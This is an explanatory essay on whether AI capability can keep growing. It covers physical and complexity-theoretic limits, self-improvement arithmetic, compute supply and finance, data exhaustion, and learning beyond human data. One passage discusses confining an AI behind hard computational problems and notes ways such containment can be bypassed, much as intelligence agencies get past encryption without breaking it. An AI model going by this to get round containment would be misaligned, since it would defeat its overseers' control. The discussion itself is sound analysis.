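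So the brain may be fairly close to the best possible performance per watt, but a machine can use more watts. A data centre that draws a gigawatt has 50 million times the brain's power supply. Present chips also use far more energy than Landauer's limit requires. The gaming card in Byrnes's argument draws about 450 watts to deliver 8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, which is roughly two million times the minimum energy if each operation erases a thousand bits.

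Other physical limits are even further away. Bremermann's limit, which follows from quantum mechanics and relativity, caps the processing rate of a kilogram of matter at about 10⁵⁰ bits a second. That is far beyond a brain's processing rate under any plausible conversion between bits and operations. The speed of light limits how quickly the parts of a computer can exchange messages, but it also leaves a lot of room. Nerve signals travel at up to about 100 metres a second, so they take at least 1.5 milliseconds to cross a brain 15 centimetres long. Light travels 450 kilometres in that time.

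### Problems that outgrow any computer

Complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. A problem is in the class NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, where "quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size. A problem is NP-hard if a quick method for solving it would give a quick method for every problem in NP. Finding the shortest tour of a list of cities is NP-hard. So is satisfiability, or SAT, which asks whether some choice of true or false for each variable in a logical formula makes the whole formula true. Nobody has found a quick method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists, though they haven't proved it.

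A SAT formula with n variables has 2ⁿ possible assignments, so each added variable doubles the work for a program that tries them all. Since 2²⁰ is about a million, a computer that can just manage 100 variables would need about a million times the compute to manage 120, and about a trillion times to manage 140.

Pebblebed's 2025 essay *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* argues from this sort of arithmetic that a superintelligence would run into hard problems just as people do. Hardness is a property of the problem, so it applies to every possible solver, and hard problems are common in practical life. The essay suggests that engineers could even confine an AI behind such problems, much as cryptographers protect a message by forcing an attacker to solve one.

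### Would each mind build a less able successor?

The writer Ramez Naam applied similar reasoning to AI that designs better AI. In "The Singularity Is Further Than It Appears", he supposed that the difficulty of designing a mind might grow as the square of its ability. An AI twice as able as the whole team that built it could do twice the team's work, but that would raise the ability it can reach by a factor of only √2, or about 1.41. By this arithmetic, the AI's successor would be about 70% as able as the AI itself (1.41/2), so there would be no runaway self-improvement.

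This starting point is odd, because a team whose work is only enough for a mind of ability 1 could never have built an AI of ability 2. In a follow-up post, Naam assumed instead that a designer of ability 1 can build a mind of ability 2. That AI does twice the work and builds a successor of ability 2.8. The table continues the series under three assumptions about difficulty, using a simple model in which each generation does work in proportion to its ability.

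| Difficulty of building a mind of ability a | Ability of successive generations | Levels off at | Levels off at, with ten times the work per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2, 4, 8, 16 | never | never |
| a² | 2, 2.8, 3.4, 3.7 | 4 | 40 |
| eᵃ | 2, 2.7, 3.0, 3.1 | 3.1 | 6.1 |

Naam was right that improvement levels off when difficulty grows faster than ability, but it levels off above the human team's ability, and that level rises when each generation gets more time or hardware. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern quotes Naam at length and makes a similar objection to assuming fixed resources. Gwern adds that an AI could always copy itself, producing an equally able successor with almost no effort. Nobody has measured how the difficulty of designing minds grows, so these arguments don't show where a real ceiling would be.

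### How people solve hard problems anyway

Gwern breaks the wider argument into several premises: most important tasks are NP-hard or worse; agents can solve such tasks only at small sizes, so the best agent can solve only slightly larger instances than its rivals; solving slightly larger instances brings only slightly more benefit; and these slight gains never add up to much. The argument needs every premise to hold, and Gwern thinks nearly all of them are weak.

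The proofs of hardness concern methods that give an exact answer in every case, including the worst, which people rarely need in practice. Programmers have found exact shortest tours of up to 85,900 cities. For a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world, they have found a route within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. One planning program solved a SAT problem with almost 20 million variables in under 15 seconds, because ordinary planning problems have regularities that a good program can use. *10 quick takes about AGI* makes the same point, that NP-hardness rules out a quick method for arbitrary instances but leaves open whether someone can solve a particular one.

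A hard problem can sometimes be replaced with an easier one. For example, a warehouse robot that steers badly can follow barcodes on the floor. Naam gave chemistry, including protein folding, as an example of a hopelessly hard calculation, and exact simulation is indeed infeasible for large molecules. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 avoided much of the difficulty by learning to predict folded shapes from proteins whose structure biologists already knew.

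Gwern next replies that complexity theory ignores constant factors, so two solvers' running times can grow at the same rate while one solver is a million times faster. In the same amount of time, the faster solver can handle inputs a thousand times larger if running time grows as the square of input size, but only about 20 elements larger if running time doubles with each added element. For problems of the second kind, speed and extra hardware are therefore not enough to support Gwern's case, which depends entirely on approximations and shortcuts.

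People depend on shortcuts too. Gwern quotes the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, who notes that if NP-hard problems have no quick solution, that would plausibly restrict human brains as much as electronic computers. To outdo people, machines would need better rules of thumb than the ones evolution gave us, not perfect methods. A barrier that stops everyone at 120 variables is little evidence of who does better on smaller problems, or on problems that nobody solves exactly.

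The last links concern rewards, which can be large even when an advantage is small. A horse can win a race by a fraction of a second, and an investor who beats the market by 1% a year eventually gets very rich. In Gwern's chess example, the rating gap between Magnus Carlsen at his peak and the 2016 Komodo program gives Komodo an expected score of 94% per game. If we treat that as its chance of winning each game, Komodo would win a five-game match about 99.8% of the time. But small advantages don't compound like this everywhere. A hospital scheduler who saves 1% on this week's rota saves about 1% next week as well.

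Cryptography is the best case for Pebblebed's side, because its designers choose problems with no convenient regularities. But Gwern notes that the US National Security Agency still got at encrypted information without solving the hard mathematics, by intercepting computers in the post, tapping cables and obtaining keys through the courts. Containing an AI with hard problems would therefore also require locks, guards and software without mistakes.

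### What happened when accepted barriers fell

Most claims that a problem is hard rest on unproven assumptions, and some of the best-known assumptions were disproved in October 2026. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem asks for the shortest route between every pair of points in a network of n points, which takes about n³ steps with the textbook method. Decades of effort had produced only tiny improvements, so researchers assumed that no method could lower either exponent and used that assumption to argue that many other problems were hard.

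*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowered the exponents to 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for shortest paths. Anthropic's Claude discovered the algorithm, Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it, and Claude checked the main results in the proof-checking program Lean. Earlier researchers had shown how to convert both problems into a question about triangles in a network, to show that the triangle question must be hard. The new algorithm answers a version of that question quickly by calculating only the entries it needs from a large table of products. The old conversions therefore now give faster methods for 3SUM, shortest paths and many related problems.

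These algorithms are faster only asymptotically. For a list of a billion numbers, n² is about 1.017 times n^1.9992, so the saving is under 2%. Halving the work would require a list of about 10³⁷⁶ numbers. These figures ignore the constant factors, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams call enormous. They expect better exponents to follow, but say their methods don't seem to work for general satisfiability.

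Later that month, algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. This was a claim about 3-SAT, the version of SAT in which each clause of the formula has at most three variables. It held that in the worst case the work must grow by at least some fixed percentage with every added variable. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the new running time as

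2^O(n log log n / √log n)

where the percentage slowly shrinks towards zero as the formula grows. This bears directly on the doubling example, since it means that the cost of 3-SAT doesn't have to explode quite so steeply for ever. But the growth is still nearly exponential. It fits an older conjecture from 1990, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, and Brunner and colleagues show that many known hardness results survive under that conjecture with exponents only slightly lower.

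The new methods outperform older ones only on problems far too large to arise in practice. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, estimates that even an improved version overtakes the best older algorithms only at about 2^(8.6 billion) variables, a number with around 2.6 billion digits. No algorithm of the same general design could gain anything below about 2^6000 variables, and the observable universe contains fewer than 2^300 atoms.

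Pebblebed's essay relied on complexity theory being mathematically sound, and the October results are a reason to be somewhat less confident in the theory's unproved parts. However, those results have barely changed how much computation the hard problems require at any size a computer could hold.

### What free computation would leave unsolved

Marcus Hutter's AIXI is a mathematical description of an agent with unlimited computing power. Its hypotheses are the environments that count towards the Legg-Hutter score, and it initially gives them the same weights as the score does. After each observation, it updates the weights by the rules of probability and chooses the action with the highest expected reward over its whole future. As Genewein and colleagues explain, no agent can get a higher Legg-Hutter score. An agent specialised for a particular environment may still beat AIXI there.

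AIXI's score is a strict ceiling, because nothing added to AIXI can raise it. No computer can run AIXI, though programs can approach it from below. People also score below it, but nobody knows by how much.

AIXI also starts out ignorant and can learn only from what it observes. A yes-or-no observation can at best halve a set of equally likely explanations, so finding the right one among a million takes about 20 observations, however intelligent the observer. If a human scientist needs 200 observations, a better reasoner could manage with a tenth as many, but not a hundredth.

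Some data is never collected, a problem the economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski discuss in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*. In July 2025, about 67% of households responded to the main US employment survey, down from nearly 90% a decade earlier. Election polls often get answers from fewer than 2% of the people they contact. Suppose two thirds of households answer a survey and 60% of those say yes to some question. With no information about the third that didn't respond, the true share could be anywhere from 40% to 73%. Surveying ten times as many households at the same response rate would not narrow that range.

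A statistician can narrow the range by assuming that households that didn't respond resemble those that did, but the answer is then only as reliable as that assumption. Medicine has a gap that is even harder to close, because nobody can observe how a patient who took one drug would have fared on another. Dominitz and Manski see no sign that AI built on present machine-learning methods will handle such gaps better than people do.

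The claim that cleverness doesn't help is plainly right for anyone who has only the survey. The 40% and 73% figures come from simple arithmetic, which a competent person can already do perfectly. Getting further requires a different kind of data, such as tax records for the people who wouldn't state their income. An abler reasoner might think of sources that others had missed, but would still need access to them.

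Chaos limits prediction in a similar way. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every two days, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more accurately adds only about 20 days of useful forecast, and a million times more accurately adds about 40. The gain is smaller in the real atmosphere, because errors in its smallest eddies grow much faster. One commenter on *10 quick takes about AGI* extends the point to human affairs, where a planner can't be certain who will notice a plan or how they will react.

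Choosing the best action may be impossible even without chaos. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that real decisions involve so many interacting variables that no physical computer could evaluate every outcome. Three hundred yes-or-no variables have about 10⁹⁰ combinations. This rules out perfect decisions for any agent, including people, who manage by attending to what seems relevant. Heylighen accepts that AI may come to make better decisions than humans, provided it learns its values instead of relying on programmers to specify them.

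Unpredictable processes can still be controllable. Gwern quotes a remark attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann: "All processes that are unstable we shall control." A cyclist can't predict every wobble a minute ahead, but she can correct each one as it starts. A machine that watches more closely and reacts faster than a person can could control many processes it can't forecast, though weather and stock markets are much harder to control than bicycles.

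### Waiting for the world

Experiments take time, however fast the experimenter thinks. A chemical reaction runs at its own rate, and a study of five-year survival after surgery takes five years. Genewein and colleagues point out that an AI could propose new physical laws or biological mechanisms at digital speed but would still have to test them at the speed of the physical world, because nobody can simulate organisms, economies or the weather precisely enough to replace real-world tests.

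The effect on a whole project is easy to calculate. If a share w of the time is unavoidable waiting and everything else becomes s times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. Suppose a ten-year project consists of two years of waiting and eight years of thought. If thought becomes ten times faster, the whole project becomes about 3.6 times faster. Even if thought took no time, the project would still take two years, so the speed-up cannot exceed five times.

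The share of waiting isn't a constant of nature, however. A better scientist picks more informative experiments, and a richer one runs more of them side by side. If that cuts the two years to one, the limit doubles to tenfold. Another commenter on the same forum post notes that machine learning already reduces the number of experiments that researchers need in drug development and materials science. Where each experiment depends on the result of the last, extra laboratories don't help. And in every version of the sum, waiting slows discovery down without limiting how able the discoverer can become. (Experiments on AI itself mostly wait for computers, which raises different questions.)

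### Diminishing returns to reasoning

Critics can make a good case for a ceiling without any theorem. Suppose a doctor uses patients' medical notes to predict how well they will recover. 70% of the variation between patients comes from things nobody has measured, and the doctor's judgement already accounts for 25 of the other 30 points. A perfect reasoner with the same notes could account for at most five more. Even those would come slowly if each point took several times as much thought as the one before. If most valuable work is like this, a machine could be vastly more intelligent than any person and still look only slightly better at its job.

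This probably describes some work quite well. It would put the ceiling near human level on individual tasks without limiting intelligence in general. That would seriously disappoint anyone who expects superintelligence to transform everything.

The weak spot is the 25 points, which are invented. A real figure is hard to get until something outperforms the best person. Chess grandmasters once looked close to perfect, but as Gwern notes, we now know that they make mistakes constantly. The 70% can also change, since a doctor can order another test.

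Gwern's comparison of animals suggests that low returns can still have large consequences. Humans have 113 times as many neurons as a cat, and although each extra neuron probably added less than the one before, humans went to the moon. A commenter on *10 quick takes about AGI* points out that someone who had never seen a modern processor might well guess that designing one would take an impossible amount of trial and error. Human engineers managed it, which the commenter considers weak evidence that other daunting design problems have shortcuts too.

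## How long can the supply of computing power keep growing?

Physics allows vastly more computation than anyone does today, so for now the supply depends on what people can build and pay for. Genewein and colleagues attribute the growth of effective compute to three factors. Each year, a dollar of hardware buys about 1.5 times as much computation, the industry spends about 2.5 times as much money, and better algorithms need only about a third of the computation for the same result. Together, these factors multiply effective compute by 11.25 a year, which they round down to ten.

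Spending is the factor that most obviously can't keep growing at that rate, because it would exceed the size of the world economy within about five years. The table shows how much growth in computing power would remain if spending stopped growing.

| What keeps improving | Growth in effective compute per year | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, spending and algorithms | 11.25 times | 2.9 years |
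| Chips and algorithms | 4.5 times | 4.6 years |
| Chips alone | 1.5 times | 17 years |

The middle row assumes that algorithms would keep improving at the same rate, but they might not. In the MIT experiments described earlier, most of the gains from better algorithms appeared only on larger computers. At worst, if spending froze, almost all the remaining improvement would come from better chips.

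### Checking the three factors

Newer data support the figure for chips. Epoch AI estimates that the performance buyers of AI chips got per dollar rose by about 49% a year from early 2023 to the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Over that period, growth was 6% a year until mid-2024 and then roughly 100% a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

The figure for spending growth is too high. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, also gives 2.5 times a year, but for the total computing power of the AI chips sold, which already includes the improvement in chips. Dividing out that improvement (1.49 times a year) leaves spending growth of only about 1.7 times a year. That fits Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which reports that the largest cloud companies have been raising their capital expenditure by roughly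 70% a year. For the industry as a whole, effective compute is growing about 7.5 times a year (2.5 × 3).

The leading developers have been growing faster than that. Since 2020, the compute used to train frontier language models has risen fivefold a year and the cost of training them 3.5-fold. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, total compute spending has grown fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Genewein and colleagues' figure of 2.5 lies between the growth rates of the industry and its leaders.

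Growth in the largest training runs may have slowed, though. Public estimates suggest that GPT-6 Astra used less than twice as much training compute as Grok 4, which came out fourteen months earlier, in July 2025. The fivefold trend would have given more than six times as much. Some of the newest models have no public estimate, so a larger run may be missing from the record.

Algorithms are the largest and least certain of the three factors. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three estimates, which imply that the compute needed for a given result halves every six to eight months, or falls about 2.8-fold to fourfold a year. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because one is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and another is inferred from prices. Genewein and colleagues also cite an estimate of sixfold a year.

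### The falling cost of a fixed job

Genewein and colleagues leave out the growth in spending, which doesn't make anything cheaper, and round 4.5 down to a fourfold fall in cost each year. At that rate, a job for AI that costs $1 billion in computing today would cost about $244,000 after six years (a fall by a factor of 4⁶, or 4,096), about $15,000 after eight, and just under $1,000 after ten.

Nearly all of that depends on algorithms. With better chips alone, the same job would still cost about $88 million after six years. Genewein and colleagues also warn that much useful work may need newer and larger models, and that competition could lead people to use more computing. In cyber-defence, for example, cheaper AI lets both attackers and defenders use more of it.

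Customers have seen prices fall even faster. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price available. From April 2024 to November 2025, the price of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year. In September 2026, Epoch AI put the fall at thirteenfold. An older Epoch AI study found falls of ninefold to 900-fold, depending on the level of performance. It compared prices per token, which can mislead because a reasoning model may use so many tokens that its answer is expensive even when each token is cheap.

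Prices can also fall because sellers accept less profit. If a company spends $20 on computing and charges $100, competition could force the price down to $25 without any technical progress. To separate the effect of competition from that of technical progress, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which any company can download and host, so sellers have little room for a markup. They attributed the faster fall in the price of closed models to competition. After they also removed the effect of cheaper hardware, the remaining fall in price was about threefold a year, which they credit to better algorithms.

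Computing power doesn't always get less expensive as technology improves. In the first months of 2026, the hourly price of using a GPU rose by about 30%, and Epoch AI thinks the most likely reason is that Anthropic and OpenAI were buying up capacity. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) described paying customers of Anthropic facing usage limits and outages.

How fast the cost of using AI falls depends heavily on what is held fixed. The consultancy Gartner (2026) forecasts that running a trillion-parameter model will cost providers over 90% less in 2030 than in 2025. That is a fall of only about 1.6-fold a year, close to the improvement in chips alone, presumably because fixing the model's size rules out switching to a smaller one that is just as good. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) finds that prices halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones. These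 falls are also slow, probably because each year's economy model is better than the last.

The best available models have become more expensive to use. Gundlach and colleagues find that the cost of running frontier models on their benchmarks rose between threefold and 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. On the graduate-level science questions, about half of the measured progress coincided with higher spending per question. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that these higher costs will last, since reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) improves models mainly by teaching them to make use of longer outputs. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of any given level of ability falls fast. Both claims can be true if last year's level of ability keeps getting cheaper while each new frontier model costs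 more to run than the previous one did at release.

### Have chips stopped improving?

Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University known for his work on running models with less hardware, thinks the growth is nearly over. His essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025) starts from the problem that Cannell raised about fetching numbers from memory. Smaller transistors make arithmetic more efficient, but he argues that the resources needed to move data grow with the square of the distance. A chip's larger memory caches are slower than its small ones, even though they use the same technology, because they are further from the arithmetic units. Memory now fills almost the whole chip. He says engineers could easily build a chip that does 10¹⁹ operations a second, but they couldn't supply it with data fast enough for it to be useful.

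Dettmers argues that performance per dollar peaked around 2018 and that later gains came from features designers can add only once. For example, designers cut the number of bits used to store each number from 16 to 8 and then to 4, which leaves hardly any to remove. He expected improvements in how whole racks of chips work together to run out in 2026 or 2027. He also holds that each equal step of progress in AI takes exponentially more resources. Better chips used to offset that increase, but without them costs grow exponentially too, so he expected scaling to last only one more year, or perhaps two.

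Dan Fu, who leads Together AI's team for low-level chip software, published a reply within about a week. According to Together AI's summary, *Yes, AGI Can Happen* (2025), leading training runs often use only about 20% of the arithmetic their chips could do, and running a finished model often uses less than 10%. Better software could recover much of the rest. Fu also pointed out that the models of 2025 were trained on older hardware, so they couldn't show what clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest chips would make possible.

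The 20% figure supports Fu less than it seems to. Perfect software would raise it fivefold at most, and frontier training compute has been growing fivefold every year, so the gain would equal about one year of growth at that rate. Much of the idle time may also come from the problem Dettmers describes, chips waiting for data. Dettmers kept to that explanation when he debated Fu on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026).

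Dettmers's claim about 2018 has weaker support. By Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia's 2025 GB300 chip costs about 5.5 times as much as its 2016 P100 did, after inflation, and does roughly 200 times as much computing, or about 37 times as much per dollar. The measure of computing multiplies the number of operations by the number of bits in each, so switching to numbers with fewer bits doesn't raise it. But it relies on peak speeds from specification sheets, which Dettmers dismisses when memory can't supply data fast enough.

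A fairer test of Dettmers's view is the index that Epoch AI's *AI chips* introduced in November 2026, which also accounts for memory and the links between chips. On this index, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. If data movement were becoming the tighter limit, capacity for running agents would be expected to grow more slowly than raw computing power. Some of the gain may come from the rack-level improvements that Dettmers expected to run out by 2027, so he could still be right about the years after that.

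His deadline for scaling also runs to the end of 2027. So far the models haven't levelled off. Epoch AI's index of capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived in late 2024, compared with 6 a year for models that don't reason. That fits Fu's expectation that newer hardware would bring better models, though nobody outside the companies can say how much of the improvement came from hardware rather than new training methods.

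Dettmers's history also overstates the role of better chips. If training compute grew fivefold a year and its cost grew 3.5-fold, better chips contributed a factor of only about 1.4 a year, and most of the growth came from exponential increases in spending. Growth would therefore slow less than he suggests if chips stopped improving, and more if budgets stopped rising.

### Electricity, chips and money

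OpenAI's data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of electrical capacity at the end of 2023 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Each year, capacity tripled while computing power grew about fourfold, so more efficient chips reduced the electricity needed only slightly. Another four years of tripling would take OpenAI to 154 gigawatts by the end of 2029. The consultancy McKinsey projects that all data centres together will need 156 gigawatts in 2030, according to The Information. OpenAI forecasts slower growth, with capacity reaching the low double digits of gigawatts in 2027.

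Building a gigawatt data centre takes about two years. A developer needs a large grid connection, permits and, increasingly, the support of local residents. Local opposition has already delayed or blocked some projects. Developers can move to other towns, so opposition doesn't cap the national total, but it makes suitable sites scarcer and projects slower.

Chips are in short supply, but the leading developers can still take a larger share of them. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15–20% of the world's working AI compute. If they start from 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples, they will use around 80% within five years. After that, their compute could grow only about as fast as chip production. The computing power of new chips grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since. Epoch AI sees hints of a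 further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. But the computing power of the Google chips shipped by its partner Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

Of the possible constraints, the sources disagree most about money. The Information calls capital the primary bottleneck and cites an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that a gigawatt can cost $50 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. Its evidence is Anthropic's expansion, for which lenders have committed nearly $50 billion, even though the company's annualised revenue was less than $9 billion when it announced the plan. About $34.5 billion of this pays for Google's chips and the rest for five data centres.

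Broadcom, which earns money from every chip, has promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of those loans if Anthropic stops paying. The main part of that debt pays 5.75% interest. Lenders who lack Broadcom's guarantee and get repaid last demanded 8.5%. Google similarly guarantees the rent on the data centres. If AI earns less than expected, the suppliers will lose sales and have to pay out on their guarantees at the same time.

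The Bank of England has warned that debt-funded AI investment could threaten financial stability. This warning is compatible with Epoch AI's conclusion, which is about whether lenders are willing now. Lenders could quickly change their minds, and money would then become the tightest constraint on the growth of computing power.

Even with willing lenders, the recent pace of growth couldn't last long. Capital expenditure on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's output, and it already took up most of the operating profits of the cloud companies leading the expansion. If spending is $1 trillion in 2027 and chips improve 1.5-fold a year, quadrupling the world's computing power every year would require spending to rise about 2.7-fold annually. It would reach $19 trillion in 2030, roughly a sixth of the world's current output. Epoch AI thinks such growth is feasible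 only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy. Epoch AI was more optimistic in its 2025 study for Google DeepMind, which concluded that the obstacles to continued scaling up to 2030 could probably be overcome.

### Delay or ceiling

If spending stopped growing, the world's total computing power would still rise, because each year's purchases add to the chips already installed. Suppose purchases of computing power have been growing 2.5-fold a year, and then budgets freeze while chips keep improving 1.5-fold a year. Ignoring chips that wear out, the installed total grows 1.9-fold in the first year and 1.7-fold in the second, and the growth rate gradually falls towards 1.5-fold. After ten years the total is about 100 times its starting level, which it would have reached in five years at the old pace.

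That is a serious delay for anyone counting on the next generation of models. It matters much less for work that existing models can already do, since better chips and algorithms would keep making that work cheaper.

It would take much more than frozen budgets to stop AI from improving. If chips also stopped improving, those budgets would buy the same amount of computing every year, and the first tenfold increase in the installed total would take 15 years. Eventually new chips would only replace worn-out ones, and the total would stop growing. Even then, AI could keep improving until researchers ran out of better algorithms. Chip sales up to the end of 2025 show no sign of such stagnation, so a slowdown in supply would most likely delay more capable AI by some years, as in the forecast by Whitfill and colleagues.

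## Can a system trained on human work surpass it?

More chips help only if the models running on them have something to learn from, which so far has mostly been text that people wrote. Good text is running out, and a model that learned to predict it perfectly would apparently write as people do, mistakes included. If so, AI could approach human level but never get far past it, however much computing power developers bought.

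*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI probably can't do better than a very intelligent person who remembers all of human knowledge. A person with an IQ of 150 who grows up in the rainforest, the post says, will be very good at identifying plants but won't suddenly discover quantum physics. If developers already train on a tenth of all books and web pages, and each step up in ability takes ten times the data of the last, using all the remaining text would allow only one more step. The post also argues that recording people's daily lives would add little, because books already condense what humanity has learned, and that simulations contain only what their programmers knew.

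Nobody like that exists, so even this ceiling is well above the best human expert in breadth.

### When good text runs out

The best-known forecast comes from Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI. In 2022 they expected developers to use up high-quality text by 2026. In 2024 they revised the forecast and estimated the usable stock of public text at about 300 trillion tokens, after adjusting for quality and for the gains from training on the same text several times. They expected the largest training runs to need all of it between 2026 and 2032.

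A rough calculation gives a similar date. Meta trained its Llama 3 models of 2024 on about 15 trillion tokens, a twentieth of the stock. By the Chinchilla rule, training data should grow as the square root of compute, so if compute grows fivefold each year, models need about 2.2 times as much text each year. At that rate, training data would grow twentyfold in just under four years and equal the whole stock in 2028.

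Genewein and colleagues still cite the 2024 forecast, and they call it undeniable that models are growing faster than the supply of useful new text. But they also report that later stages of training, often on artificial problems, have begun to use as much compute as text prediction, or more. So running out of text would limit only part of current training.

Economists disagree about how much a data shortage would matter. Cunningham and colleagues list several works that treat data as a possible bottleneck and one that doesn't, on the grounds that most algorithmic progress lets a model learn more from the same text. A commenter on the forum post argues that better algorithms must be possible, since people need much less data than language models. The post's author doubts that people are a fair comparison, because evolution may have given them a head start.

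### How a predictor can outdo the people it predicts

Predicting what someone will write can be harder than writing it. A chemist who reports that a reaction yielded 43% got the number by running the experiment. A model that could predict the number from the first half of the paper would have to understand the reaction better than the chemist did beforehand. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, made this point in his 2023 essay "GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators". A model that predicted human text perfectly would therefore surpass human ability, but training may not get anywhere near that.

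A model can also beat the people it learned from because their mistakes partly cancel. Suppose eleven doctors must choose between two diagnoses, and each is right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 92% of the time. If the illness is deceptive and each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 25% of the time. And if all eleven learned the same mistake from the same textbook, voting won't correct it.

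Language models can take something like a vote among the people whose work they were trained on, without being instructed to. For example, 40% of players might find the best move in a chess position, while the rest split evenly among six blunders, 10% each. A model trained on their games learns these percentages. If it picks moves in proportion, it finds the best move 40% of the time, like the average player. If it always picks the likeliest move, it always finds the best one in this position. Developers can adjust this with a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, the model samples in proportion to its probabilities, and lower settings favour the likeliest choice. At 0.5, the model squares each probability and rescales the results, which raises the best move's share to 73%.

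*Transcendence* (2024), by Edwin Zhang and colleagues, tested this by training models on online chess games between players below a chosen rating. Models trained on players rated up to 1,000 or up to 1,300 played at about 1,500 when the temperature was close to zero. A model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them. The researchers think this is because stronger players' games were less varied, with fewer differing mistakes to cancel out. They also proved that in their setting a model can't beat its best teacher at a temperature of 1, because its expected score is the average of the teachers' scores.

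All of these models played at an amateur level. Voting removes scattered errors, but it will never select a move that almost no player considers. When most players make the same mistake, a low temperature makes the model repeat it every time.

### How a system makes its own training data

AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that Jones's Hex players copied, learned without any human games. Given a position, its neural network assigns a probability to each move and estimates who will win. A search then explores possible continuations, spending more time on promising moves, and produces revised probabilities. The program plays a whole game against itself this way. Training then adjusts the network so that its initial probabilities come closer to the revised ones, and its estimates closer to the game's actual result.

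Suppose the network gives a capture a probability of 60% and a quiet sacrifice 5%. The search finds that the capture loses a piece three moves later and ends up spending most of its time on the sacrifice. After training, the network favours the sacrifice before any search, so the next search can start from there and look further ahead. The loop keeps producing better data as long as the network with search plays better than the network alone.

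DeepMind's 2017 paper on AlphaGo Zero, the version of this program that played only Go, shows how large that difference can be. The trained network had an Elo rating of 3,055 when it played its first choice of move without search, and 5,185 with search. DeepMind also trained a network of the same design on expert human games. This second network predicted expert moves better than the self-taught one. But the self-taught program was beating it within a day of training, so at least in Go, getting better at imitating people was not the same as getting better at the game.

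The rules of a game determine the winner without extra work or error. As the forum post points out, a simulated game is also a real game, which isn't true of a simulated kitchen or hospital.

Developers have found something similar with language models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as sums with a known result or code that must pass tests. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes a batch of attempts at each problem, the program marks them, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that this method raised a model's score on the AIME, a hard American mathematics contest, from 15.6% to 71.0%. The model was shown no human solutions during this training.

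### Does such training add abilities?

In reinforcement learning, a model has nothing to learn from if every attempt at a problem fails. A model that can solve a problem once in ten thousand attempts will almost certainly fail if it gets only sixteen. So reinforcement learning might only make a model do reliably what it could already do occasionally.

Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University argued for this in April 2025. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, using a measure called pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the original (base) models usually caught up and passed them when both had many attempts. On one set of quantitative problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more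 problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts.

A simplified case shows how this can happen. Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems 5% of the time, and training then makes it solve six of them every time and the other four never. The trained model scores 60% however many attempts it gets. The base model scores 5% with one attempt and practically 100% with 256. Training has made the model much more useful but reduced the number of problems it can solve.

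Two replies followed within about two months. Xumeng Wen and colleagues objected to the measure. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Wen's team used another model to check the reasoning and counted an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer were right. By that measure, the trained model stayed ahead at every number of attempts.

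Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia instead suspected that earlier experiments had stopped too early. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 varied problems. The trained model solved some logic puzzles that the original had failed at every attempt. Gains were smallest where the original was already strong. This is better evidence of new abilities, but the starting model had already learned from a much larger model's written reasoning, so it may have needed less training to reach them.

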